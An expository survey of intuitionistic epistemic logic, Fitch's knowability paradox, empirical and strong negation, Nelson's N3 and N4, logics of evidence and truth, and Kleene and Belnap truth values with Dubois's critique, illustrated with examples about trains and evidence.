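Percival attacked the theorems of IEL before the logic existed, because they also follow from other intuitionistic principles. He read ¬ᵢKA ↔ ¬ᵢA as saying that A is false exactly when nobody knows it. He objected that if ¬ᵢA is a mathematical truth, it is necessary, whereas whether anyone knows A seems contingent. Artemov and Protopopescu answer that if A is necessarily false, nobody could ever know it, so not knowing it is also necessary. More importantly, both sides of the equivalence are claims about which proofs and verifications are possible, not about anyone's state of mind.

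Percival also read ¬ᵢ(¬ᵢKA ∧ ¬ᵢK¬ᵢA) as the claim that no statement stays undecided forever, which he thought obviously false. The theorem makes a weaker claim, ruling out only a stage from which nobody could ever verify A or its negation. An inquiry could still go on forever without settling A, as long as a way to settle it remains open at every stage. The replies to Percival are good, but they require accepting that the formulas do not describe ignorance.

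Timothy Williamson objects to co-reflection, A → KA. He distinguishes a proof-token, which is one carrying-out of a proof at a particular time, from a proof-type, which is what tokens with the same structure and conclusion share. He reads KA as "at some time, someone has proved A". A proof of A → KA would then have to be a method that turns tokens of the same type into tokens of the same type. Suppose Mira works through the same proof of A on Monday and again on Tuesday. The method turns the Monday token into a proof that she proved A on Monday, and the Tuesday token into a proof that she proved it on Tuesday. These proofs have different conclusions, so they differ in type, and the method does not meet the requirement.

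Artemov and Protopopescu reply that the proof reading does not involve time. Checking a proof establishes that a verification exists, regardless of when anyone carried it out. This is convincing for their K, but Williamson's K is about events in time, and for that notion his argument stands. Artemov and Protopopescu concede something similar for the view of intuitionists such as Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf, who think of proofs as timeless objects that exist whether or not anyone has found them. If truth is the existence of such a proof, and knowledge requires somebody to be aware of it, co-reflection fails and only A → ◇KA is left. Co-reflection therefore holds only if truth and knowledge are both actual or both potential.

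Defenders of KA → A, who include Williamson and Carlo Proietti, have built intuitionistic logics of knowledge that keep it. Crispin Wright calls it non-negotiable because an operator without it could not stand for knowledge. Artemov and Protopopescu answer that the principle everyone accepts is that nobody can know a falsehood, and that weak factivity, KA → ¬¬A, captures this. Classically, weak factivity is equivalent to KA → A. IEL also keeps the double negation of every theorem of S5, including ¬ᵢ¬ᵢ(KA → A). It keeps KA → A whenever A is a negation (line 6 above), so knowledge that something is false always yields a refutation.

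Accepting both KA → A (T) and co-reflection gives KA ↔ A, which makes K redundant. Adding excluded middle to IEL has the same effect, since KA → ¬¬A then gives KA → A. An intuitionist has to choose between T and co-reflection, and the choice depends on whether the knowledge in question can come without a proof. Given the wallet and the protocol, it seems right to keep co-reflection and weaken T.

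### The answer to Fitch

Fitch's argument, set out in the second section, goes from "every truth is knowable" to "every truth is known". Most intuitionists who have replied agree that the conclusion is absurd and try to avoid it. Williamson, for example, points out that the last step removes a double negation, so in intuitionistic logic the argument yields only A → ¬ᵢ¬ᵢKA.

Artemov and Protopopescu accept the conclusion of Fitch's argument, A → KA. The formula looks absurd if truth is classical, because it then makes us omniscient. If truth is proof, it means only that a proof is also a verification. Their logic takes the formula as an axiom, so it doesn't need Fitch's argument. They also reject knowability as the definition of intuitionistic truth. They define a true claim as one that has a proof, and knowability follows from that.

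This removes the paradox for anyone who understands truth as proof, but it leaves the worry that there are truths nobody knows yet. W. D. Hart, who noticed early on that reading a proof gives you knowledge of what it proves, thought there were surely such truths and concluded that this "reflects poorly on intuitionism". Artemov and Protopopescu rightly say that he has gone back to the classical reading of "true". But IEL cannot express his thought when truth means proof either. In IEL, "A, and nobody can ever verify A" is a contradiction, and no formula expresses "A, and nobody has verified A yet".

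### Putting proof inside a classical logic

Lewitzka (2016), in *Epistemic extensions of combined classical and intuitionistic propositional logic*, gets the missing formulas back by starting from classical logic. Excluded middle holds, K stands for classical knowledge, and □A means that A has a proof in the intuitionistic sense. The system then has separate formulas for things that IEL runs together:

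| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬□A | There is no proof of A, though one may be possible |
| □¬A | A proof of A is impossible |
| ¬KA | The agent does not know A |
| K¬A | The agent knows that A is false |

The logic stays partly intuitionistic because its rule for adding a box applies only to axioms. Excluded middle is a theorem but not an axiom, so A ∨ ¬A always holds, while □(A ∨ ¬A) may not. Co-reflection takes the form □A → □KA. The axiom KA → ¬¬A implies KA → A by excluded middle. As in IEL, what has a proof is known and what is known is true, but "true" now means classically true.

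With classical knowledge, ¬KA → K¬A would again make KA equivalent to A. In EL5, the strongest of the systems, Lewitzka instead proves the weaker law that if the agent does not know A, she knows that A has no proof.

1. □A → KA (co-reflection and □B → B)
2. ¬KA → ¬□A (from 1, by contraposition)
3. ¬□A → □¬□A (an axiom of EL5)
4. □¬□A → K¬□A (line 1, applied to ¬□A)
5. ¬KA → K¬□A (from 2, 3 and 4)

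The agent also always knows whether A has a proof (K□A ∨ K¬□A). This is a strong idealisation, and it comes from line 3, which is negative introspection for proof. It would suit someone who can search a complete library of proofs, as the timetable database could search its list. A mathematician who has missed last week's news does not fit, because by line 1 she knows everything that anyone has proved. (Adding line 3 does not make the logic of proof classical, as it did under Gödel's translation. Here a single box in front of a formula marks intuitionistic truth, with no boxes inside the formula.)

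To show that □KA → □A is not a theorem, Lewitzka builds a model in which every claim has a value between 0 and 1. A claim is true if its value is above 0, and it has a proof only if its value is exactly 1. The agent knows every claim whose value is at least b, for some fixed b strictly between 0 and 1. The model has room for every case discussed so far:

| Value of p | p | Kp | □p | K¬p | Situation |
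|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | false | proved |
| at least b, below 1 | true | true | false | false | known without a proof |
| above 0, below b | true | false | false | false | an unknown truth |
| 0 | false | false | false | true | refuted |

The third row is Hart's case of a truth that nobody knows. In the second row, KA has a proof but A does not, as after a zero-knowledge protocol.

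Proof is a demanding standard outside mathematics, so *Belief, knowledge and evidence* (2023) reads □A in a system of this kind as "there is evidence of A". The system must then drop the axiom that a proof of a disjunction requires a proof of one of its parts. For example, Mira has conclusive evidence that the train is either running or not running, without any evidence about which.

### A negation about present evidence

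The other remedy keeps intuitionistic logic and adds a second negation. Satoru Niki traces the idea to Heyting, who distinguished mathematical negation, which reduces a claim to absurdity, from a "factual" negation about the present state of our knowledge. Heyting thought only the first belonged in mathematics. Michael De formalized the factual kind in *Empirical Negation*.

De and Omori, in *More on Empirical Negation*, use Goldbach's conjecture to explain why empirical negation is needed. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had settled it when they wrote. If we express "nobody has decided the conjecture" with ¬ᵢ, the formula means that any evidence of a decision would lead to an absurdity. That would make the conjecture undecidable, but we meant only that there is not enough evidence yet.

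Everyday claims are harder to handle. Suppose someone spends the day counting the leaves in a garden and mistakenly arrives at ten thousand. The claim that there are ten thousand leaves is false, but the miscount can't be turned into a proof that 0 = 1. Artemov and Protopopescu argue that the proof reading applies outside mathematics, since its clauses don't mention numbers and law courts also work with conclusive evidence. The example suggests that negation is the hardest part of that reading to extend to everyday claims.

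De and Omori use the same stages of information and mark one as the *base state*, where we are now. Their *empirical negation* of A, written ¬ₑA here, is true at any state exactly when A is not true at the base state. ¬ₑA means "there is not sufficient evidence at present that A".

We can add this clause to the models of IEL. Suppose Tom has shown nothing to anyone, and let state 1 be the base state. Mira knows neither p nor ¬ᵢp at state 1, so ¬ₑKp and ¬ₑK¬ᵢp are both true there. Together they mean that she does not know whether p, which IEL could not express. At state 2 she does know p, but ¬ₑKp is still true because it is about state 1. Similarly, if nobody had verified p on Monday, that remains so on Tuesday, even if somebody has verified it by then. Whatever is true at a state stays true at later states, so co-reflection still holds. One instance of it is ¬ₑKp → K¬ₑKp, which means that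 Mira always knows about her ignorance.

The two negations obey almost opposite laws. N stands for the negation at the top of each column.

| Law | N is ¬ᵢ | N is ¬ₑ |
|---|---|---|
| A ∨ NA | fails | holds |
| A → NNA | holds | fails |
| NNA → A | fails | holds |
| N(A ∧ B) → (NA ∨ NB) | fails | holds |
| (A ∧ NA) → B | holds | fails |
| (A → B) → (NB → NA) | holds | fails |

The laws that fail for ¬ₑ fail because → depends on later states, where A and ¬ₑA can both be true. They are valid as rules of inference about the present. For example, everything follows from A and ¬ₑA at the base state. In a paper on actuality operators, Niki and Omori show that ¬ₑ¬ₑA is true at a state exactly when A is true at the base state. Doubling the negation therefore gives an operator for "A holds as things stand now".

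Williamson had argued that no empirical negation could be this weak. He says any negation must at least be inconsistent with what it negates, so ¬ᵢ(A ∧ ¬ₑA) should hold, and ¬ₑA → ¬ᵢA would follow. Then "A will never be decided", written ¬ₑ(KA ∨ K¬ᵢA), implies ¬ᵢ(KA ∨ K¬ᵢA). This is equivalent to ¬ᵢKA ∧ ¬ᵢK¬ᵢA, the contradiction from IEL. De and Omori agree that present evidence can never support both A and ¬ₑA. But ¬ᵢ(A ∧ ¬ₑA) also covers future evidence, which may support A while confirming that A had no support before.

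The reply blocks the contradiction but does not fully defend the sentence Williamson was discussing. If ¬ₑ means that there is not enough evidence at present, then ¬ₑ(KA ∨ K¬ᵢA) means that nobody has settled A so far, which is much weaker than saying nobody ever will.

Niki and Omori (2022) explain in *Another Combination of Classical and Intuitionistic Conditionals* that classical negation, which is true at a state whenever A is not true there, conflicts with the requirement that truths persist, because A can become true at a later state. Earlier combinations of classical and intuitionistic logic gave up full persistence. Defining negation by whether A is true at the base state preserves it, and ¬ₑA ∨ B then serves as a classical "if A then B" alongside the intuitionistic one.

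### Work from 2025 and 2026

IEL is now part of a larger family of logics. Sato's survey presents IEL⁻ as the basic intuitionistic logic of □ with the axiom A → □A added. Propositional lax logic has the same axiom, with a different interpretation. Sato also reports that Krupski and Yatmanov found a proof system for IEL and showed that deciding whether a formula is a theorem of IEL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain intuitionistic logic.

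Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, extends the approach to groups. [α]A means that A follows from what the members of group α know between them, and ⟨α⟩A means that A is compatible with it. Classically, ⟨α⟩ is [α] with a negation on either side. In IEL, ¬ᵢK¬ᵢA is equivalent to ¬ᵢ¬ᵢA, which doesn't depend on any particular agent, so compatibility needs its own operator. Balbiani proves completeness for systems with co-reflection and for rival systems that keep [α]A → A instead.

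Li's paper, from November 2026, answers part of a question that Sato had left open. A logic has *uniform interpolation* if, for any formula and any basic claim p in it, a single formula without p sums up everything the original implies about other matters. Intuitionistic propositional logic has this property. Li proves that IEL⁻, IEL and every logic between them lack it, using the formula

(q → p) ∧ (Kp → p) ∧ (p → r).

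Since q implies p, Kq implies Kp, which implies p and hence r. The same reasoning works for KKq, KKKq and so on, so the formula implies every member of the series q → r, Kq → r, KKq → r, and so on. Li shows that any consequence without p follows from some member of the series. A summary without p would therefore follow from one member and also have to imply the next, which is impossible because each member is strictly stronger than the one before.

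The series never levels off because in IEL KKq does not imply Kq. Verifying that somebody has a verification of q is less than verifying q, just as Mira's knowledge of Tom's theorem is less than a proof. In a classical logic with axiom T, KKq implies Kq by that axiom. The negations ¬ᵢKKq, ¬ᵢKq and ¬ᵢq, however, are all equivalent in IEL.

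## How can a logic tell "refuted" from "not proved"?

Suppose Mira learns that the 9.15 can't leave from both platform 1 and platform 2. Let A be the claim that it leaves from platform 1, and B the claim that it leaves from platform 2. In intuitionistic logic, she can now assert ¬ᵢ(A ∧ B), but she can prove neither ¬ᵢA nor ¬ᵢB because she doesn't know which platform is wrong. The logician David Nelson objected to this in *Constructible Falsity* (1949). An intuitionistic proof of "A or B" has to prove one of the two, while a disproof of "A and B" may leave open which one fails. According to *A Kleene-inspired sequent system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth* (2026), Nelson wanted a logic for number theory with constructive features that intuitionistic logic lacks.

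Stephen Kleene used numbers to encode evidence that an arithmetical claim is true. Nelson built on this method by adding a parallel relation for evidence that a claim is false, as *A Logical Interpretation of Two-Sided Type Systems* (2026) explains. A number that encodes evidence against "A and B" identifies which part fails and contains the evidence against that part. Evidence against "all swans are white" has to include a particular swan that isn't white. An intuitionistic disproof doesn't need such a swan, since it only has to derive an absurdity from the assumption that all swans are white.

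*Strong negation*, written ~A, holds when somebody has direct evidence against A. It also works for the garden example from the previous section. If a careful count finds nine thousand leaves, it directly refutes "there are ten thousand", and nobody has to turn the count into a proof that 0 = 1.

### Separate conditions for verifying and refuting

The models use the same information states as before, but each basic claim now has two lists of states, those that verify it and those that refute it. Once a state verifies or refutes a basic claim, every later state does the same. A state may be on neither list. The conditions for other claims follow from these lists.

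| Claim | A state verifies it when | A state refutes it when |
|---|---|---|
| ~A | it refutes A | it verifies A |
| A ∧ B | it verifies both | it refutes at least one |
| A ∨ B | it verifies at least one | it refutes both |
| A → B | it and all later states verify B if they verify A | it verifies A and refutes B |

The main laws of strong negation can be read off the last column:

- ~~A ↔ A
- ~(A ∧ B) ↔ (~A ∨ ~B)
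- ~(A ∨ B) ↔ (~A ∧ ~B)
- ~(A → B) ↔ (A ∧ ~B)

These laws let us move every ~ inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic claim, so a refutation always depends on evidence about basic claims. They also yield the property Nelson wanted, *constructible falsity*: if ~(A ∧ B) is a theorem, then ~A is a theorem or ~B is.

1. ~(A ∧ B) is a theorem (assumption), so ~A ∨ ~B is one too.
2. Suppose that neither ~A nor ~B is a theorem. Then some state s in some model doesn't verify ~A, and some state t in some model doesn't verify ~B.
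3. Put a new state before both s and t, at which there is no evidence about any basic claim.
4. The new state doesn't verify ~A, since by persistence s would then verify it. For the same reason, it doesn't verify ~B.
5. So the new state doesn't verify ~A ∨ ~B, which contradicts line 1.

An odd consequence is that ~(A ∧ ~A) is not a theorem. By the laws above, it is equivalent to ~A ∨ A, which requires evidence either for or against A, and for many claims nobody has either.

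Nothing so far prevents a state from both verifying and refuting the same claim. Nelson's original logic, now called N3, forbids this for basic claims, which rules it out for all claims. Vorob'ev first axiomatised N3 in 1952, according to *Abstract argumentation and answer set programming* (2022). N4, which Almukdad and Nelson published in 1984, allows a state to do both. *Bilateralism with incompatible proofs and refutations* (2025) treats the two logics as expressing different notions of falsity.

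In N3, a refuted claim can never be proved:

1. A state verifies ~A (assumption), so it refutes A.
2. Every later state refutes A too (persistence).
3. None of these states verifies A (N3 allows no conflicts).
4. So the first state verifies ¬ᵢA.

This gives the law ~A → ¬ᵢA, and line 3 is the step that fails in N4. When Mira reads "running" on the board and hears "cancelled" over the loudspeaker, one state in N4 can verify both p and ~p without verifying that the station is under water. In the previous section, the European who believed that all swans are white ended up believing everything once black swans appeared. In N4, the old and new evidence only conflict. But the lists are persistent, so the old evidence never goes away. N4 can represent a miscount that a second count contradicts, but not the decision to discard the first count.

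### An inquiry into an opening day

Suppose Mira is writing a history of her station and has three claims about the day it opened.

- p: the first train ran on time. The stationmaster's log shows that it left forty minutes late.
- q: the mayor was on board. A letter in a box that Mira hasn't opened yet confirms it.
- r: the driver had skipped breakfast. Nobody wrote this down, and everyone who could have known is dead.

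State 1 is today, and state 2 is the day she opens the box. Both states refute p, only state 2 verifies q, and neither has any evidence about r. In N3, state 1 then verifies the following:

| Claim | A | ~A | ¬ᵢA | ¬ᵢ~A | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | yes | yes | no | refuted |
| q | no | no | no | yes | not proved yet |
| r | no | no | yes | yes | nobody can ever prove or refute it |

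Strong negation distinguishes p from r, which intuitionistic negation treats alike. The last row also describes a case that the logic IEL could not. In IEL, "nobody can ever verify A, and nobody can ever verify its negation" is a contradiction, because the negation is ¬ᵢA. If the negation is ~A instead, the claim is consistent, and it is true of the driver's breakfast.

The middle row shows a limit that N3 shares with IEL. Whatever a state verifies stays verified, so no formula of N3 can express that q is not proved *yet*. N3 would need something like De and Omori's empirical negation to express this.

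### When contraposition fails

In most logics, "if A then B" implies "if B is false, then A is false". This law fails for strong negation. In the same inquiry, no state verifies r, so state 1 trivially verifies r → p. State 1 also verifies ~p, from the log. But it doesn't verify ~r, because there is no evidence about the breakfast.

This loss matters because much ordinary refutation works by contraposition. A hypothesis implies a prediction, the prediction turns out false, and we reject the hypothesis. In N3, A → B and ~B together still give ¬ᵢA, so we can conclude that nobody will ever verify the hypothesis, but not that anyone has refuted it. In N4 we can't conclude either.

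A second drawback is that equivalent formulas are no longer interchangeable. For example, ~(p → p) is equivalent to p ∧ ~p, but adding another ~ in front of each gives p → p, which is a theorem, and ~p ∨ p, which is not. *Modelling sources of inconsistent information in paraconsistent modal logic* (Sedlár and Majer, 2019) gives a similar example for a related logic. One formula can safely replace another only if the two are equivalent and their strong negations are too.

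The usual repair, described in *A basic system of paraconsistent Nelsonian logic of conditionals* (2023), is a strong implication that has contraposition built in:

A ⇒ B = (A → B) ∧ (~B → ~A).

State 1 doesn't verify r ⇒ p. One could even take ⇒ as basic, since in N3 the formula A ⇒ (A ⇒ B) is equivalent to A → B. Sedlár and Vigiani (2026), in *Modal Extensions of Generalised Nelson Logics*, report that N3 is in this sense the same logic as F\*\*, which John Slaney and others devised in 1989 for claims about an undetermined future. But the repair introduces another oddity, because A ⇒ (A ⇒ B) no longer implies A ⇒ B, so it matters whether an argument uses a premise once or twice. Refuting a hypothesis also becomes harder, since one must already have a way to turn evidence against the prediction into evidence against the hypothesis.

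### What refutes a claim to knowledge?

When K is added to a logic with strong negation, we need separate conditions for when a state verifies "the agent knows A" (KA) and when it refutes it, whereas classical logic needs only the first. Sergei Odintsov and Heinrich Wansing gave the simplest conditions in their 2010 logic BK. A state verifies KA if every state linked to it verifies A, and refutes KA if at least one state linked to it refutes A. BK has no stages, so it can also include a classical negation ¬, and ¬KA is true at a state whenever that state does not verify KA.

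Sedlár and Majer read the linked states as an agent's sources. Suppose Mira has two sources, the board and the loudspeaker, on whether the train is running (p), and neither contradicts itself. In each row below she doesn't know p, so ¬Kp is true.

| Board | Loudspeaker | ~Kp | K~p |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | no | no |
| "running" | silent | no | no |
| "running" | "cancelled" | yes | no |
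| "cancelled" | "cancelled" | yes | yes |

So ~Kp falls between not known and known to be false. Unlike ¬Kp, it requires at least one source with evidence against p, but it doesn't require that every source have such evidence. This makes ~Kp a poor translation of "somebody has refuted the claim that Mira knows", since anyone who saw that both sources were silent could refute that claim without any evidence about the train. "Some source disputes p" is a closer translation.

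Reading the logic in terms of sources helps distinguish kinds of contradiction. In Sedlár and Majer's example, Alice says that a politician wants to admit many refugees and also that he wants to keep all foreigners out. She got the first claim from a newspaper and the second from her friend Cathy. Bob tells the police that he was out of town, then later tells them that he was at home, and he can support neither claim. Sedlár and Majer define an operator that means "supported here, and also by some source". It applies to each of Alice's claims but not to their conjunction, and it applies to neither of Bob's claims. If Cathy turns out to have written the newspaper article, both of Alice's claims have the same source, and the operator also applies to their conjunction.

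Combining K with stages of information makes persistence harder to preserve, because a new source could appear and remove knowledge that an agent had. Sedlár and Vigiani keep BK's two conditions and restrict the links. Every source at a later stage must extend one the agent already had, and every source she had must have a successor. Gao, Kozhemiachenko and Olivetti (2025), in *Paraconsistent Constructive Modal Logic*, leave the links unrestricted and make the conditions cover later stages too. A state refutes KA only if, at that stage and at every later one, some linked state refutes A. They also allow one set of links for verifying KA and another for refuting it, because finding evidence for something and finding evidence against it may be independent activities.

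Odintsov and Wansing had tried other options in 2004. Their weakest constructive system doesn't connect refuting "A is known" with the possibility that A is false, and a stronger one adds that connection as an axiom. In a third system, which uses a single set of links, knowing "A or B" no longer implies that the agent either knows A or considers B possible. Sedlár and Vigiani's logic keeps this implication. For belief, these differences matter less than the fact that none of these logics treats all contradictions as equivalent. In N4, for instance, p ∧ ~p and q ∧ ~q are not equivalent. Gao and colleagues point out that they are equivalent in even weak classical logics of belief, so whoever believes one contradiction believes all of them.

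Strong negation also gives another way out of Fitch's argument, which depends on deriving a contradiction from K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Wansing's *Diamonds are a philosopher's best friends* (2002) replaces ¬ with a strong negation that allows contradictions, so deriving one from an assumption doesn't refute the assumption, and the argument fails. The weaker intuitionistic conclusion, that whatever is not known is not true, doesn't follow either.

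### Marking some evidence as reliable

N4 can represent conflicting evidence, but it treats a rumour and an official announcement alike. *Logics of evidence and truth* add an operator ∘, where ∘A means that the information about A is reliable. Strong negation then behaves classically for A:

- ∘A, A and ~A together entail everything.
- ∘A entails A ∨ ~A.

Rodrigues and Coniglio (2026), in *Positive, Negative, and Reliable Information in a First-Order Logic*, treat positive, negative and reliable information as three basic notions. Information may be reliable only if it points one way, which leaves six possibilities. (The four without ∘ are the truth values of Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn, which the next section takes up.)

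| What Mira has on p, "the 9.15 is running" | p | ~p | ∘p |
|---|---|---|---|
| a text from a friend: "running" | yes | no | no |
| a text from a friend: "cancelled" | no | yes | no |
| two texts that disagree | yes | yes | no |
| nothing | no | no | no |
| a working board: "running" | yes | no | yes |
| a working board: "cancelled" | no | yes | yes |

Reliable information about the parts of a statement can provide reliable information about the whole. If Mira has reliable information that the 9.15 is cancelled, she has reliable information that "the 9.15 and the 10.05 are both running" is false, whatever she has heard about the 10.05. To have reliable information that both are running, she needs reliable information that each one is.

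The first-order version covers statements about individual things and about all or some of them. Each basic predicate, such as "is running today", has three lists: trains for which there is information that they are running, trains for which there is information that they are not, and trains for which the information is reliable. A train on the third list must be on exactly one of the other two. Earlier first-order logics of this kind left the value of ∘A partly open even when everything else was settled, but here the lists for each predicate fix the value of every statement.

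Equivalent formulas are interchangeable again, even inside a negation. But the logic has no counterpart to Nelson's →, so "if A then B" has to be written as ~A ∨ B, which is a weak conditional. If Mira's texts about the 9.15 conflict, the one reading "cancelled" establishes "if the 9.15 is running, the café is open", and the other establishes that the 9.15 is running. She still can't conclude that the café is open. The inference is valid if ∘p holds.

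With the operator, disjunction is no longer constructive as Nelson wanted, because from ∘p alone we can infer p ∨ ~p without being able to infer either part. This fits Mira's position when she has watched Tom read a working board but hasn't seen it herself. The logic also takes reliability as given, so someone has to decide that the board deserves the mark and the friend doesn't, and the rules only determine what follows.

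### Does a logic need a symbol for refutation?

Nelson's logics separate "refuted" from "not proved" by giving each claim two sets of conditions, one for proving it and one for refuting it. Strong negation, ~, only lets the language express the second set. In systems with rules both for asserting claims and for denying them, ~ converts between denials and assertions. Ian Rumfitt designed a system of this kind for classical logic, and Allan Gibbard noticed that it becomes N4 if we drop two principles, that no claim is both assertible and deniable and that every claim is one or the other.

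A logic can have both verification and refutation conditions but lack ~. "And", "or" and Nelson's → cannot define ~ in such a logic. Take a model with one state that verifies every basic claim and refutes none. That state also verifies every formula built with these three connectives and refutes none. But it would have to refute any formula that meant ~p, because it verifies p.

Simonelli (2026), in *On the Definability of Strong Negation in Bilateral Logics*, shows that a single connective can be enough. His example is A | B, a constructive version of "not both". A state refutes A | B when it verifies both A and B, and verifies A | B when it and all later states refute B if they verify A. Then ~A is definable as (A | (A | A)) | A:

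1. Any state that verifies A refutes A | A.
2. So every state verifies A | (A | A). Call this formula X.
3. A state verifies X | A exactly when it refutes A (from 2, by the condition for verifying and persistence).
4. A state refutes X | A exactly when it verifies A (from 2, by the condition for refuting).

Simonelli also considers pairs of connectives in which one has conditions that concern only the present state, as "and" and "or" do, and the other has conditions for verification or refutation that involve later states, as → does. Of the 64 such pairs, 36 define strong negation. In 28 of these, one connective defines it alone, and in the other eight both are needed. One of the eight consists of the conditional ⊃ and the operation ⤙. A state verifies A ⊃ B when it refutes A or verifies B. It verifies A ⤙ B when it refutes A and verifies B, and it refutes A ⤙ B when it and all later states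 refute B if they refute A. Every state therefore refutes A ⤙ A, so A ⊃ (A ⤙ A) amounts to ~A. Hrafn Valtýr Oddsson had earlier defined ~ in a well-known logic of proof and refutation, but with four connectives.

The result depends on how a logic refutes conditionals. In *connexive* logics, a state refutes "if A then B" when verifying A would lead to refuting B, now or later, so the state need not verify A itself. Wansing, Niki and Drobyshevich proved in 2025 that strong negation is not definable in one such logic with four connectives. Simonelli finds a connexive "not both" that defines strong negation by itself, but a connexive conditional paired with a connective like "and" or "or" defines it only if one of the two already does.

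## Can "unknown" be a truth value?

Nelson's logics use two records for each claim, while a simpler method gives each claim a single mark. If a timetable computer has no information about the 9.15, it marks "the 9.15 is running" as "unknown", a mark known in databases as a null value. It then uses fixed tables to work out the marks of longer statements, as elementary logic does with "true" and "false". The tables are quick and easy to use, but no set of tables gives the right answer for every statement with unknown parts.

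### Kleene's three values

Stephen Kleene published the best-known three-valued truth tables in 1952. He was studying computations that may never finish, so his third value meant "undefined", but in the same book he suggested reading it as "unknown". False ranks lowest, then unknown, then true. "And" takes the lower value and "or" takes the higher. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. The symbol for this negation here is ~, because ~A is true only when A is marked false, not whenever A fails to be marked true.

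| One part | Other part | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

*Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction* (Dubois, 2010) shows that these entries come from taking "unknown" to mean that a claim is either true or false, with both still possible, and then checking each possibility. If A is false and B is unknown, "A and B" is false whether B is true or false, so the table has "false". If A is true and B is unknown, "A and B" could be true or false, so the table has "unknown".

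A formula whose basic claims are all unknown is itself unknown. Kleene's logic therefore has no theorems, not even "p or not p".

### A computer with several informants

Nuel Belnap added a fourth value in the 1970s, building on work by J. Michael Dunn. He imagined a computer that answers questions from what various sources have told it. As the survey *Multiple-valued Logics* describes the situation, each source is reliable on the whole but sometimes wrong. The computer never deletes a report, so it may end up with reports that contradict each other. For each basic claim there are four possibilities:

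- *true*: some source has reported that it is true, and none that it is false;
- *false*: some source has reported that it is false, and none that it is true;
- *both*: there are reports on both sides;
- *neither*: there are no reports.

The rules for longer statements are those of Nelson's logic without the stages of information, so "A and B" needs support for both parts, while evidence against one part is enough to refute it. A value combined with itself stays the same, and the remaining new cases are these:

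| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | true | both | true |
| both | false | false | both |
| neither | true | neither | true |
| neither | false | false | neither |
| both | neither | false | true |

The last row is surprising. Suppose the board shows that the 9.15 is running (p), the loudspeaker announces that it is cancelled, and nobody has mentioned whether the café is open (q). The announcement refutes "p and q", and no source supports the whole statement, so its value is plain "false". The board supports "p or q", and nothing refutes it, so its value is plain "true".

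If no two sources ever disagree, the value "both" is never used, and Kleene's tables remain. If every source has an opinion on everything, "neither" is never used, which leaves Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox. Its tables are the same as Kleene's, but the middle value means "both true and false".

### Why no table works

Didier Dubois argued in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), and in several papers since, that these logics confuse truth values with states of information. His main argument is a short proof. Suppose that Mira has no information about whether the train is running (p) or whether it is raining at Tom's destination (q), and that the two are unrelated.

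1. The train is either running or not, so "p or not p" should have the value "true".
2. Both p and "not p" are unknown. A table takes account only of the values of the parts, so "unknown or unknown" must be "true".
3. "p or q" may turn out true or false, so it should have the value "unknown".
4. Both p and q are unknown, so "unknown or unknown" must be "unknown".

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so no table for "or" can get both statements right. Dubois makes the argument without q, because "p or p" should also be unknown. The same problem arises for "and", since "p and not p" should be false while "p and p" should be unknown. Adding more truth values doesn't help as long as p, "not p" and q all get the same one, and Mira's information gives no reason to treat them differently.

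Kleene's table gets line 1 wrong. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic has an "or" that makes "unknown or unknown" true. This gives the right answer for "p or not p", but it would also let Mira conclude that the train is running or it is raining, just because she knows nothing about either.

Kleene's calculation goes wrong because it treats the two parts of a statement as if they could vary separately. For "p or not p", it includes a case in which both p and "not p" are false, which can't happen. The remedy is to work out the whole statement's ordinary truth value in each possible world and then see which values come up. For "p or not p", only "true" comes up. Bas van Fraassen proposed this method, called *supervaluation*, in which a statement is "super-true" if it is true on every way of settling the open questions. That is also the truth condition for K in possible-worlds models. Supervaluation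 keeps every law of classical logic, but the values of p and q no longer determine the value of "p or q".

Any statement that Kleene's tables mark "true" is true in every world that fits the marks on the basic claims. The tables fail to mark some other statements "true" even though they are also true in all those worlds. This never happens when each basic claim occurs only once in the statement, because the statement's parts can then vary independently.

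The objection is to reading the third value as "unknown". In *Borderline vs. Unknown*, Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry compare this reading with another, using an example about four men.

| Name | Tall | Single |
|---|---|---|
| John | true | true |
| Paul | borderline | true |
| George | false | unknown |
| Ringo | false | false |

Paul's height is known, but "tall" has no sharp boundary and he is a borderline case. George is either single or not, and someone doesn't know which. So "George is single or not single" is clearly true, while "Paul is tall or not tall" is arguably only half-true. Kleene's tables fit Paul's case much better than George's, although supervaluationists would deny that the sentence about Paul is half-true.

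### How much the reply answers

Dubois acknowledges Belnap's warning that the four values describe the computer's information and not the facts. Wansing and Belnap (2010) defended Belnap's logic in *Generalized truth values*, replying directly to Dubois. A generalised truth value is a set of ordinary truth values that records which ones the sources have reported. "Both" is the set containing true and false, and "neither" is the empty set.

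If the values are records of reports, line 1 of the proof no longer holds. Nobody has told the computer "the train is running or not running", so marking that statement "neither" is correct. The defence succeeds on this point because the proof shows that no table can describe what someone *knows*, and a record of reports doesn't have to do that.

It does less well against two other difficulties. Belnap wanted his tables to settle "how the computer should answer questions about complex formulas". If Mira asks the computer whether the train is either running or not running, the useful answer is "yes". Any program that can reason should be able to give that answer, but a record of reports doesn't provide it.

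The other difficulty is that some entries don't match anything a source has reported. Dubois takes one claim with the value "both" and one with the value "neither", as with the train (p) and the café (q), and considers four statements:

| Statement | Refuted by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The train is running and the café is open | the loudspeaker | false |
| The train is running and the café is not open | the loudspeaker | false |
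| The train is not running and the café is open | the board | false |
| The train is not running and the café is not open | the board | false |

One of the four statements must be true, but the tables also make "one of these four is true" false, though no source has reported that. The loudspeaker's announcement rules out two of the statements and the board rules out the other two, and the tables combine these refutations as if they came from one source. So a statement can have the value "false" even if no single source would deny it, because the sources between them have denied all its parts.

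### A logic on two levels

Dubois concluded that a logic should express ignorance in its language, not as a truth value. He and Mohua Banerjee developed MEL, a simple logic that does this. *A simple logic for reasoning about incomplete knowledge* (Banerjee and Dubois, 2014) gives the full system.

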